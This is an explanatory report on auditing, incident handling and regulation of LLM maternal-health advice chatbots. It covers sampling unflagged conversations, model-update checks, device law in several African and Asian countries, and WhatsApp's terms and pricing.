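Alerts miss problems their designers didn't include. One pregnant woman wrote to Noora Health that she had completed nine months and her operation date had passed. The system found no symptom because its vocabulary had no entry for an overdue pregnancy. An alert built on the same vocabulary would also have missed her message, so the second check should use a different model and ask a broader question, such as "Could this person need care today?" Someone also has to read the alerts, which would take 100 minutes a day if there were fifty and each took two minutes.

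Weekly log review can find problems that nobody thought to write an alert for. Jha and colleagues publish the procedure they use for MATRI. The team removes duplicates and separates messages with content from greetings and thanks. Reviewers then record:

- whether the user asked a complete question, wrote a fragment or answered a prompt;
- the topic;
- missed emergencies, correct and needless escalations, and refusals;
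- technical faults, such as wrong calculations, forgotten context, failed searches and slow replies.

They also note patterns that recur, save examples and recommend changes.

Filtering messages can hide problems. If 50 women ask the same question and get the same bad answer, removing duplicates leaves one case, so the reviewer should record how many women received it. Filtering out thank-you messages would hide a fault like the one in Kenya, where a polite "sawa" closed the session just after a warning. Reviewers should open the whole thread whenever a message worries them.

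Jha and colleagues do not treat the reviewers' risk labels as clinical judgements or calculate a rate of harm from them. If an operator uses such a review to tell a funder "we found three missed emergencies this month", that number is a minimum. Operators can rarely read every message. MATRI's LLM version received 45,995 messages with content during the pilot, and reading them at one minute each would take about 770 hours. A more realistic start is a trained reviewer working one day a week, with a clinician to settle doubtful cases.

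### What nurses notice

Nurses can report errors as they work. At Noora Health, they mark false alarms and emergencies the software missed. Jagga and colleagues say reported misses did not increase with the new system.

Nurses' reports are limited evidence of how many emergencies the software misses, because nurses have to recognise each case themselves, in a queue the software has marked as routine, and then stop to report it. Since June 2026 the software has flagged 28,535 messages, and nurses have accepted about 23,500 of the flags. If it catches 81% of emergencies in live use, as it did in the test, it has missed about 5,500 others. The real number may be smaller because everyday messages are easier to sort than test messages.

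Having two nurses review the same messages independently gives an estimate of how many errors both miss. Suppose one nurse finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second nurse found half of the first nurse's errors, so her 15 are probably about half of the total, which would be 30. Together they found 25, which leaves about five that both missed. The number they both missed is probably higher, because errors that are hard for one nurse to spot tend to be hard for the other.

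Auditing the AI's answers takes time from the helpdesk. If the Kenyan PROMPTS team checked the answers to 1% of its 15,000 daily questions at two minutes each, it would take five hours a day, about a twentieth of the nurses' time.

### Estimating how much harm the judge misses

An LLM judge can check every conversation, but its flags alone do not show how many harmful ones it missed. To estimate that number, reviewers have to read a random sample of the conversations it did not flag. A conversation counts as harmful here if a reply could have led to harm, whether or not anyone was hurt.

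Suppose a service has 10,000 conversations a week and the judge flags 500. Reviewers read 100 flagged conversations and 200 unflagged ones, chosen at random from each group.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the week | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Conversations that reviewers read | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Harmful conversations they find | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 150 | 95 | 245 |

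Multiplying the share that reviewers found harmful by the size of each group gives an estimated 150 harmful conversations among the 500 flagged (30%) and 95 among the 9,500 unflagged (1%). The judge therefore flagged about 150 of 245 harmful conversations, or 61%. An operator that reads only flagged conversations would report 150. One that applies the sample's overall rate, 32 out of 300, to the whole week would report 1,067, because flagged conversations are heavily overrepresented in the sample.

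The estimate of 95 is weak because it depends on two conversations out of 200. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0.12% to 3.6%, or about 12 to 340 harmful conversations among the 9,500. Even if the 150 were exact, the share of harmful conversations the judge catches could be as high as 93% or as low as 31%. The 150 is also uncertain, with a range of about 105 to 200.

| Harmful conversations found among the 200 | Estimate for all 9,500 | Share the judge appears to catch |
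|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 48 | 76% |
| 2 | 95 | 61% |
| 4 | 190 | 44% |

If the true rate of harmful conversations stayed at 1%, reviewers would find none in about one week in seven, and four or more about as often. A manager who saw the weekly figures might celebrate the first result and investigate the second, although the true rate had not changed.

Monthly estimates are more precise than weekly ones. If reviewers find eight harmful conversations among 800 unflagged ones over four weeks, the estimated number of harmful conversations the judge misses narrows to between 40 and 190 a week, and the estimated share it catches narrows to between 45% and 79%. Combining the weeks works only if the service stays the same all month.

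A reviewer who wrongly marks 1 in 100 harmless conversations as harmful would, on average, mark two in the sample of 200 even if none were harmful. A second clinician should therefore read every unflagged conversation that the first marks as harmful, which takes a few minutes a week. The main sample takes about 15 hours at three minutes a conversation.

A random sample also gives little information about small groups of users. If 5% of conversations are in Assamese, a sample of 200 contains about ten of them, and finding nothing harmful in those ten is compatible with a rate of up to 26%. An operator needs a separate sample for each language. Finding nothing harmful in 59 conversations would lower the limit to 5%.

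### Asking people what happened

Logs contain only what users wrote, so an operator has to ask users about outcomes. Phoning 100 people a week for 15 minutes each would take 25 hours. Half should be people the service told to seek care, who can report that the clinic was closed, the hospital turned them away or a husband refused to pay. The other half should be people who described a symptom and received no warning, because calling only the first group would miss users the service had wrongly reassured.

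Follow-up results can be misleading when some people don't answer. Suppose an operator calls 50 people who were told to seek care, 35 answer, and 28 of those went. The operator might report that 80% followed the advice, but the true share could range from 56% to 86%, depending on how many of the other 15 went. Some of those 15 may be in hospital or dead, so it is worth contacting the relative or health worker they named at enrolment.

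An operator can use clinic records to identify women who had the worst outcomes, then review the advice it gave them. Suppose local clinics record 40 maternal deaths, stillbirths and emergency operations in a month, and the operator matches 25 of the women to its message threads by phone number. At 20 minutes a thread, a clinician could read all 25 in about eight hours. These should be mixed with 25 threads from women who had no complications, which doubles the reading time. The clinician should not know which are which, because a reader who has been told of a death will judge the advice more harshly.

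This method misses deaths at home and women who enrolled on someone else's phone. It also requires users' consent and an agreement with the health authority. Under its agreements with Indian governments, Noora Health cannot send patient data to commercial labelling firms, so its own clinicians must do the checking, and they have little time for it.

Health workers can report harm that does not appear in any record. A clinic could add one question to its admission form: "Did you ask a phone service about this before you came?" If the answer is yes, the nurse can photograph the message. The operator needs a free number for such reports and perhaps two hours a week to handle them. It should tell each person who reports what it changed, since people who hear nothing back tend to stop reporting. This channel will miss cases where the health worker trusts the chatbot or fears blame for recommending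 it.

Donated conversations, like the ChatGPT histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected, cost the most for each harm found, but they can show what users ask elsewhere. Once a year, an operator could contact 50 people whose questions it had refused and ask them to share any answers they then got from a general assistant. Volunteers will probably leave out conversations that embarrass them, which may well be the ones about abortion, violence or HIV.

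### When something has gone wrong

An operator should write its incident procedure before launch, when nobody has a mistake to defend. Liu and Liu propose that oversight of health chatbots should increase with how severe and urgent the condition is, how hard the harm is to reverse, how easily users can act on the advice, and how many people the service reaches. Nobody has tested their framework in practice, but the four factors are a sensible basis for sorting incidents. The levels and deadlines below are judgements.

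| Level | Example | First step | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A woman reported heavy bleeding and got an ordinary answer | A nurse phones her | 1 hour |
| Serious | The service gave a wrong dose, but nobody has reported an injury | Staff find everyone who received it | Same day |
| Moderate | An answer about swelling left out a danger sign, and the user had no symptoms | A clinician corrects the source | 1 week |
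| Near miss | A nurse corrected a dangerous draft before it went out | Staff add the case to the test set | Next weekly review |

Anyone on the team should be able to report an incident, and a clinician should set its level. If two clinicians disagree, the higher level applies until they agree. The team should call the user before looking for the cause.

Staff then save the message, the reply, the passages from the library, the LLM's version and instructions, and the action the software took. They can do this only while the service still has its logs. Guidelines from CERT-In, India's cyber-security agency, call for keeping logs for 180 days, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026). That is too short for a maternal-health service, because a woman who gets a wrong answer in the tenth week of pregnancy gives birth about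 210 days later. Keeping every log longer increases the risk to users' privacy, so the operator could extend storage only for threads that mention a symptom or triggered an alert.

When an LLM words each answer differently, an operator correcting wrong advice will not find everyone who received it by searching the log for one sentence. MATRI's software returns the source passages with each answer, so an operator that stores them can look up every reply that drew on a faulty passage.

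Suppose a service advised 600 women to take the wrong dose of iron over ten days, 60 women a day. About 60 of them would still be inside WhatsApp's 24-hour window. The other 540 would need a message that Meta has approved in advance. According to the Nigerian study's estimate, such messages would recover most of the deliveries that fail because of the window. The message could read "We have an update to advice we sent you. Reply 1 to read it", and the service could then send the full correction to those who reply. If two-thirds of the 540 reply, nurses would have 180 women left to phone, which would take 15 hours at five minutes each. They should begin with the women whom the wrong dose could hurt most.

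If the operator sets rules in advance for suspending a topic or language, staff don't have to argue about it while the service keeps giving bad advice. For example, the operator might suspend LLM answers on a topic after one critical incident, or after two serious incidents with the same cause in a week, until a clinician has reviewed it. It might also suspend LLM answers in a language if that language's monthly sample contains more harmful conversations than the operator has agreed to accept. Users would still get template replies and access to a nurse. The nurse on duty overnight needs a switch that turns off LLM answers without an engineer's help.

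If a topic draws 300 questions a day and 5% of the answers are harmful, suspending it for a day prevents 15 harmful answers but also withholds 285 acceptable ones. That is clearly worthwhile for medicine doses, but probably not for slightly muddled advice on diet. Before reopening the topic, the team should ask the service the original question in ten different wordings, then rerun its older tests.

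### Rechecking after a model update

Operators change models to save money or improve answers, and suppliers sometimes retire old versions. A newer model is not always safer, as the rise in high-risk ChatGPT replies showed. Where the supplier allows it, operators should lock their service to an exact model version so that the model changes only when they choose.

Before switching models, the team runs its saved emergencies through both versions and compares the results case by case. Suppose the old model caught 90 of 100 and the new one catches 83, missing eight that the old one caught and catching one that it missed. If the two were equally good, a split that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time, which is reason enough to hold off on switching. Repeated runs of the same model show how much variation to expect. Jagga and colleagues ran one configuration three times, and recall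 stayed between 86.1% and 87.0%.

Before releasing a new version to users, the operator can check it for de-escalation by running simulated conversations like those in *SIM-UT* on a spare WhatsApp number.

The next step is to give the new version to one user in ten for a week. With 10,000 conversations a week, about 1,000 would go to the new model. If the judge flagged 75 of those instead of the usual 50, the increase would be very unlikely to be due to chance. A drop in flags would be weaker evidence of improvement, because the new model may make mistakes that the judge does not detect. The 61% figure applies only to the old model, so reviewers need a fresh sample of unflagged conversations. They also need one whenever the judge changes.

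Changes to rules are easier to check. Noora Health's clinicians can add a rule without rerunning the full evaluation, which Jagga and colleagues describe as a main benefit of their design. A new emergency rule cannot make the software miss cases it used to catch, but it can raise false alarms. One rule flagged a woman who was still bleeding a month after a caesarean, so the clinicians narrowed it, but narrowing a rule can cause new misses. Ordinary software applies the rules, so the team could rerun any changed rule on the symptoms already extracted from past messages with very little effort. Changes to the vocabulary do need the full evaluation, because the vocabulary is part of the LLM's input.

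### Comparison with drug safety monitoring

Medicines also reach millions of people after trials too small to reveal rare harms. Health workers, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to a national centre, which passes the reports to a World Health Organization database run from Uppsala in Sweden. Kenya, India, South Africa and Rwanda all take part. Analysts look for drugs with more reports of a particular problem than expected, and regulators can then change the drug's label, restrict its use or withdraw it.

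An operator can see where harm is concentrated by comparing each topic's share of harmful conversations with its share of all conversations. Suppose random samples turn up 40 harmful conversations over several months, and 12 of them concern newborn jaundice, a topic that makes up 5% of all conversations. If harm were equally likely in every conversation, only about two would concern jaundice, so clinicians should review jaundice conversations first.

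Advice services are easier to monitor than drugs in two ways. Their logs record the exact words of the advice, whereas a doctor who reports a side effect may be unsure what the patient took. Operators can also count conversations, while drug monitors seldom know how many people used a medicine.

Harm is harder to connect with advice than with a drug. A drug may cause a new rash that clears when the patient stops taking it. Bad advice often harms by delaying treatment, and a death from pre-eclampsia after a falsely reassuring message looks the same as any other death from pre-eclampsia. An advice service also changes constantly. The nearest equivalent to a medicine's batch number would be a record of the model, instructions and library used for each reply.

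Doctors report only a small share of the drug side effects they see, even though they have a routine for reporting them. AI advice services have no such routine. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of India, attributes the under-reporting of AI incidents to organisations' hesitancy, voluntary schemes and a lack of incentives.

### Where an operator can send a report

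The closest thing to an international scheme for health AI comes from HealthAI, a non-profit based in Geneva. HealthAI's *What is the GRN?* describes an early warning system through which member governments can report harm from health AI to one another. India and Zambia joined HealthAI's network in 2025, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) states that Rwanda had agreed to join in early 2026. Only government bodies can be members, so a charity would have to report harm through its health ministry.

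The system may not be working yet. HealthAI's *AI Governance in Health* (December 2025) refers to work on establishing it, and a HealthAI presentation (May 2026) still listed it as something to establish.

India has several partial schemes for reporting AI incidents. CERT-In wants AI security incidents reported within six hours, but this doesn't cover harmful advice such as a wrong dose. A government white paper proposes a national database of AI incidents, according to NewKerala's *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026). *AI Incident Reporting*, from the IIT Madras research centre CeRAI, sets out a possible framework for one. The telecoms regulator's proposal, reported in Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026), covers phone companies.

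Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a public collection that includes a Chinese farmer's ruined sesame. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that editors review each submission before adding it. But *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that the database's cases mostly involve American companies and that its main sources are American and European newspapers. A missed emergency in a Kenyan village is unlikely to reach the database unless the operator submits it, after removing any details that could identify the woman involved.

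Operators can also warn each other directly. Noora Health's triage system and MATRI's live service have both used Gemini 2.5 Flash to handle Hindi messages about pregnancy. If one team finds that the model misreads a common phrase for bleeding, the other team's system probably has the same fault, and messaging them would be faster than reporting it through a database.

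## Who can hold the operator to account

An operator whose service gives dangerous advice may never have to explain that advice to anyone outside its own staff. Several bodies in Kenya, India, South Africa and Nigeria can check part of an advice service, but none checks all of it.

| Body | What it can do | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Health ministry | Set contract terms, approve content, refuse access to clinics | Services that don't need its clinics |
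| Medical device regulator | License the operator, demand evidence, suspend the product | Services with no stated medical purpose |
| Data protection authority | Investigate leaks and fine the operator | Wrong advice |
| Research ethics committee | Demand safety rules for a study, or stop it | Everything after the study ends |
| Funder | Demand results, stop paying | Services it doesn't fund |
| Messaging platform | Cut the service off | Whether the advice is correct |
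| Supplier of the LLM | Close the operator's account | What users did after reading the reply |

Ministries and funders probably have the most practical influence, because they can write their conditions into a contract. Noora Health's agreements with Indian governments, for example, already restrict who may see patient data. But funders also want their projects to succeed. IDRC, the Canadian agency, presented a PROMPTS conversation as a success when the service had overlooked possible signs of pre-eclampsia. A funder needs its own clinician to review such conversations.

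LLM suppliers also set conditions. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The supplier can close the account of an operator that breaks this rule, but it has no contact with the user.

The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on generative AI in health recommends that governments assign an agency to assess and approve these systems, "as resources permit", and require independent audits after release when many people use them. The guidance is not binding, and the condition "as resources permit" lets the countries where advice services matter most go without such an agency.

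### When advice counts as a medical device

South Africa's medicines and devices regulator, SAHPRA, classes software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease, according to its guidance *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The definition includes contraception and covers animals as well as people. A farming service that diagnoses disease in cattle could therefore be a medical device, but one that only diagnoses disease in maize is not.

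India also uses the maker's intended purpose to decide whether software is a medical device, under the *Guidance document on Medical Device Software under MDR 2017* (July 2026) from CDSCO, its drug and device regulator. Wellness apps are exempt only if they have no medical purpose, according to the industry site MedDeviceGuide. The risk class of stand-alone software depends on how serious the condition is and how much the information matters to the decision, according to the consultancy Emergo by UL. Corpseed's *CDSCO Medical Device Software Guidance 2026* notes that the guidance sets no start date or penalties of its own. The binding duties are still those in the Medical Devices Rules of 2017.

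The Pharmacy and Poisons Board regulates medical devices in Kenya, and the National Agency for Food and Drug Administration and Control regulates them in Nigeria. An operator in either country should describe in writing what its service does when a user reports a symptom, and ask the regulator whether the service needs approval.

A test based on intention gives a lot of weight to the operator's own description. Liu and Liu warn that developers can avoid pre-launch checks by marketing a product as non-clinical when it in effect performs triage or gives advice on medicines. They want regulators to look at what the system lets users do. The table applies the current test to common functions. The answers are judgements, and a regulator may disagree.

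| What the service does | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Sends appointment reminders | Not a device |
| Explains which foods contain iron | Probably not a device |
| Sorts a user's symptoms by urgency | Probably a device |
| Tells a user which medicine and dose to take | A device, probably in a high risk class |

Under this reading, a service that answers only general questions becomes a medical device once it adds triage, even though triage makes it safer. An operator might leave triage out to avoid the paperwork. A regulator could prevent this by stating that a warning to seek care does not by itself put a service in a high-risk class.

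South Africa has not yet begun registering individual devices, but a company that makes, imports or markets one needs an establishment licence and must list its products. The regulator, SAHPRA, also expects a certified quality system, clinical evidence that covers local patients, and monitoring after launch. It sorts devices into classes A to D, and software that directly influences decisions where a mistake could cause significant harm will probably fall into C or D. The maker of a class C or D device must show approval from Australia, Brazil, Canada, the European Union, Japan or the United States, or prequalification by the World Health Organization.

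### Whom to tell, and what a harmed user can claim

If a licensed device contributes to harm in South Africa, or could have, the maker must report it to SAHPRA. The regulator gives the example of a wrong diagnosis by software that delays treatment. Testers of the South African hearing service got a reassuring reply about possible meningitis. If the service counts as a device, the same reply to a real parent would be a reportable incident. If it doesn't, the operator may not be obliged to tell anyone.

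| Event | Whom the operator has to tell |
|---|---|
| Leak of users' messages in Kenya or Nigeria | The data protection authority, within 72 hours if the leak puts people at risk |
| Leak of users' messages in South Africa | The Information Regulator and the people affected, as soon as reasonably possible |
| Harmful advice from a medical device | The device regulator |
| Serious harm during a research study | The ethics committee, under the study's protocol |
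| Harmful advice from a service outside device law | Usually nobody, unless a contract requires it |

The law therefore often reacts faster to a leaked message about bleeding than to a wrong answer to it.

A user who suffers harm can sue for negligence, but she has to show that the operator owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its advice caused the harm. Liu and Liu write that responsibility is spread over developers, operators and health institutions, making it hard to say who is at fault. The user also needs a record of the conversation, which she may have deleted so that her family wouldn't see it. The operator's log may then be her only evidence, and data protection laws generally let people ask what an organisation holds about them.

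Causation is the hardest part. Suppose prompt treatment would save 40 of every 100 women with a certain complication. If a service wrongly reassures 100 such women and all of them die at home, about 40 of the deaths are due to the delay. But courts usually require proof that the advice more likely than not caused the death. Each family, suing alone, can show only a 40% chance that its relative would have lived, so all 100 families could lose.

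Other legal routes are narrow. India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 does not cover free services, so most users of charity chatbots cannot go to the consumer courts. South Africa's data protection law lets people sue over a breach without proving carelessness, and Kenya's entitles them to compensation for damage. India's 2023 data protection act provides for fines but not compensation. These data protection laws mostly concern how the operator handles data, so a woman harmed by a wrong dose gains little from them. A funder can partly make up for this by requiring the operator to carry insurance and publish a complaints procedure that users can follow by phone.

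### WhatsApp's terms

Meta can stop a WhatsApp service faster than any regulator can. Its *WhatsApp Business Messaging Policy* (2026) lets the company limit or remove, at its sole discretion, any account that harms users, breaks its rules or draws a lot of negative feedback. Meta can also change the policy without notice. Operators can appeal, but in the meantime a woman who reports bleeding could get no reply.

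The policy sets a low standard for safety. A service that replies automatically must offer "prompt, clear, and direct escalation paths", but an email address or a web form is enough, and neither helps a woman who is having a seizure. The policy also bars health messages wherever local law requires better-protected systems for them, but leaves the operator to find out where that is.

The terms of 15 January 2026 bar AI companies from WhatsApp's business platform if AI is the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality" on offer, as quoted by PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. They allow a travel company's support chatbot but not ChatGPT. MATRI seems to be allowed, because it offers maternal health advice and uses AI to deliver it. GiveDirectly's pilot in Rwanda is at greater risk of being barred, because people could ask it almost anything. Meta has wide discretion in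 interpreting the wording, so an operator gains some protection by declining questions outside its subject and by keeping the reminders and nurses that make AI only one part of the service.

The terms also make the operator fully liable to Meta for whatever its AI supplier does. The operator may not let anyone use data from the platform, even in anonymous form, to train AI systems, except a model for its own exclusive use. This could stop a charity from donating voice notes to a public collection of Hausa or Assamese speech, even though such a collection would help operators whose speech recognition fails in those languages.

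### The European order

The European Commission's order of June 2026 protects companies that compete with Meta's assistant on WhatsApp. Meta had announced a ban on these rivals in October 2025 and readmitted them in March 2026 for a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent to a ban. The order gave Meta five working days to restore the earlier terms, including free access (European Commission, 2026, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*). Breaking it could cost Meta up to 10% of its yearly turnover. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*).

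Meta said it would appeal and called the order "regulatory overreach" that lets some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free, the Associated Press reported. The Commission had already rejected Meta's argument that technical pressure justified the ban, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

The order covers the European Economic Area, which is the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Meta applies its rules by the country code of the user's phone number, so the order doesn't help a woman with a Kenyan number. Advice services don't need it either, since the terms already allow them. The order matters for low-resource settings because a competition authority made the platform change its terms within months. Nigeria's competition and consumer regulator also fined Meta $220 million in 2024 over its data practices.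 A regulator like this could ask for something more useful to patients, such as a fixed notice period before Meta suspends a health service.

### What each reply now costs

Since 1 October 2026, Meta has charged for every ordinary reply a business number sends after its first 1,000 each month (Meta, *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform*, 2026). Each charged reply costs the same as an approved message about a transaction or an update, with no volume discount, as Meta (2026) explained before the change. Incoming messages remain free.

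A reply in South Africa costs 0.95 US cents, based on *October 2026* (2026), a price update from the messaging company Gupshup. Kenya and Rwanda come under a regional rate, which Alibaba Cloud's *Rule updates* lists as 0.4 cents. Gupshup does not list this rate among its October changes. The table shows the cost for a service that receives 50,000 questions a month on one number.

| Messages sent in a month | South Africa | Kenya |
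|---|---|---|
| One reply to each of 50,000 questions | $466 | $196 |
| Two clarifying questions for each of 10,000 symptom reports | $190 | $80 |
| One follow-up to each of 2,000 urgent cases | $19 | $8 |
| Total | $675 | $284 |

In this example, the clarifying questions and follow-ups raise the bill by about 45%. Putting the questions inside one long answer could save about $80 a month in Kenya, but people in Google's tests mostly didn't answer questions placed that way. The saving isn't worth losing answers needed to decide whether a woman should go to a hospital. Follow-ups cost even less than the questions, and the nurses' time costs far more than either.

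With the charge in place, Meta stops delivering replies after the free 1,000 if it has no payment method on file. At 50,000 replies a month, the free ones run out in less than a day. Users could still send messages but would get no answer. The operator should set an alarm for undelivered replies and keep a second payment method ready.

Meta's prices also favour people who open a WhatsApp chat from an advertisement, because an operator can reply to them free of charge for up to seven days. The operator gets no such discount for a woman whom a nurse enrols at a clinic. Social media brought Farmer.Chat far more men than women in Kenya, so an operator that recruits through advertisements to get the discount could reach fewer of the users who most need help.

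### Strict approval or light rules

Supporters of strict approval can point out that many users cannot check an answer or afford a lawyer. If rules are light where regulators are weak, companies can use poor people to test products they could not sell to rich people. Liu and Liu warn of companies choosing jurisdictions in this way.

The case against strict rules starts with the argument that imperfect advice can be better than none. Under South Africa's rules for classes C and D, for example, a charity with a maternal health service in isiZulu might need approval somewhere such as Europe or Japan before it could help women at home, even though it has no reason to sell the service there. Large foreign companies can afford that approval, but most small local operators can't. People who lose a local service may then turn to a general assistant.

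Approval is also poorly suited to products that keep changing. Noora Health's clinicians keep adding triage rules, and if each rule needed a new application, known gaps would stay open during the review. American regulators can approve a maker's planned changes in advance, and SAHPRA is waiting for international guidance before deciding on a similar arrangement.

The effect of delaying a service's approval depends on where it would operate. In the earlier invented example, the service led to 14 more clinic visits per 100 women with a danger sign in a remote district, and two fewer in a town with a good clinic. If a year's wait for approval affected 1,000 such women in each place, there would be 140 fewer visits in the remote district and 20 more in the town.

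A sensible compromise would let services start quickly under enforceable conditions and require full approval only for the riskiest functions, such as recommending doses or judging urgency when no nurse reads the messages. Every service would register, publish its tests and report harm. South Africa's licence could serve as the register, though a licence for the company does not show that its chatbot recognises pre-eclampsia.

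### What a funder or ministry can require now

Without a new law, a funder can put four requirements in its next grant agreement, and a ministry can make them a condition of working in its clinics.

| Requirement | Too vague to check | Possible to check |
|---|---|---|
| Published test results | "Our AI is 95% accurate" | Emergencies tested and missed in each language, with the model version and date |
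| Incident counts | "No incidents reported" | Harmful conversations found, and how many conversations reviewers read |
| Named clinician in charge | A medical advisory board | One registered clinician who can switch off LLM answers |
| Shutdown plan | "We will inform users" | A second channel, a written final message and money set aside |

Published test results should include the failures. The operator should publish new results whenever it changes the model, because the old ones are for a version no longer in use. If the funder pays for the tests separately, the operator has less reason to skimp on them.

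Incident counts depend on how many conversations an operator reads. An operator that finds no harmful conversations among 50 could have a rate of nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. One that finds four among 2,000 probably has a rate of no more than about 0.5%, although its report looks worse. A funder that punishes the second operator gives all its grantees a reason to read fewer conversations. It should ask what each operator changed after an incident, and cut funding when an operator hides harm, not when it reports it.

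The clinician should hold a licence in the country where the users live. Her professional council can then investigate her, so a harmed user can complain to an existing body even if no regulator covers the software. She needs paid hours, a deputy, and the written right to suspend the service without asking a manager whose budget depends on usage. Without that right, she would take the blame for other people's decisions.

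A service can shut down because its grant ends, its WhatsApp account is suspended or it has a safety failure. The operator then has to find every open urgent case, hand each one to a clinic or hotline that has agreed to take it, and tell all other users where to go. A last message to 30,000 Kenyan users would cost about $120 on WhatsApp. If Meta has suspended the account, that message can't go out, so the operator also needs a contract with an SMS company and its own list of phone numbers. Because WhatsApp now lets people give a business a username instead of a number, the service has to ask for the number at enrolment. The shutdown plan should also specify who keeps the logs after the operator closes, since a family may not ask what the service told their daughter until months later.
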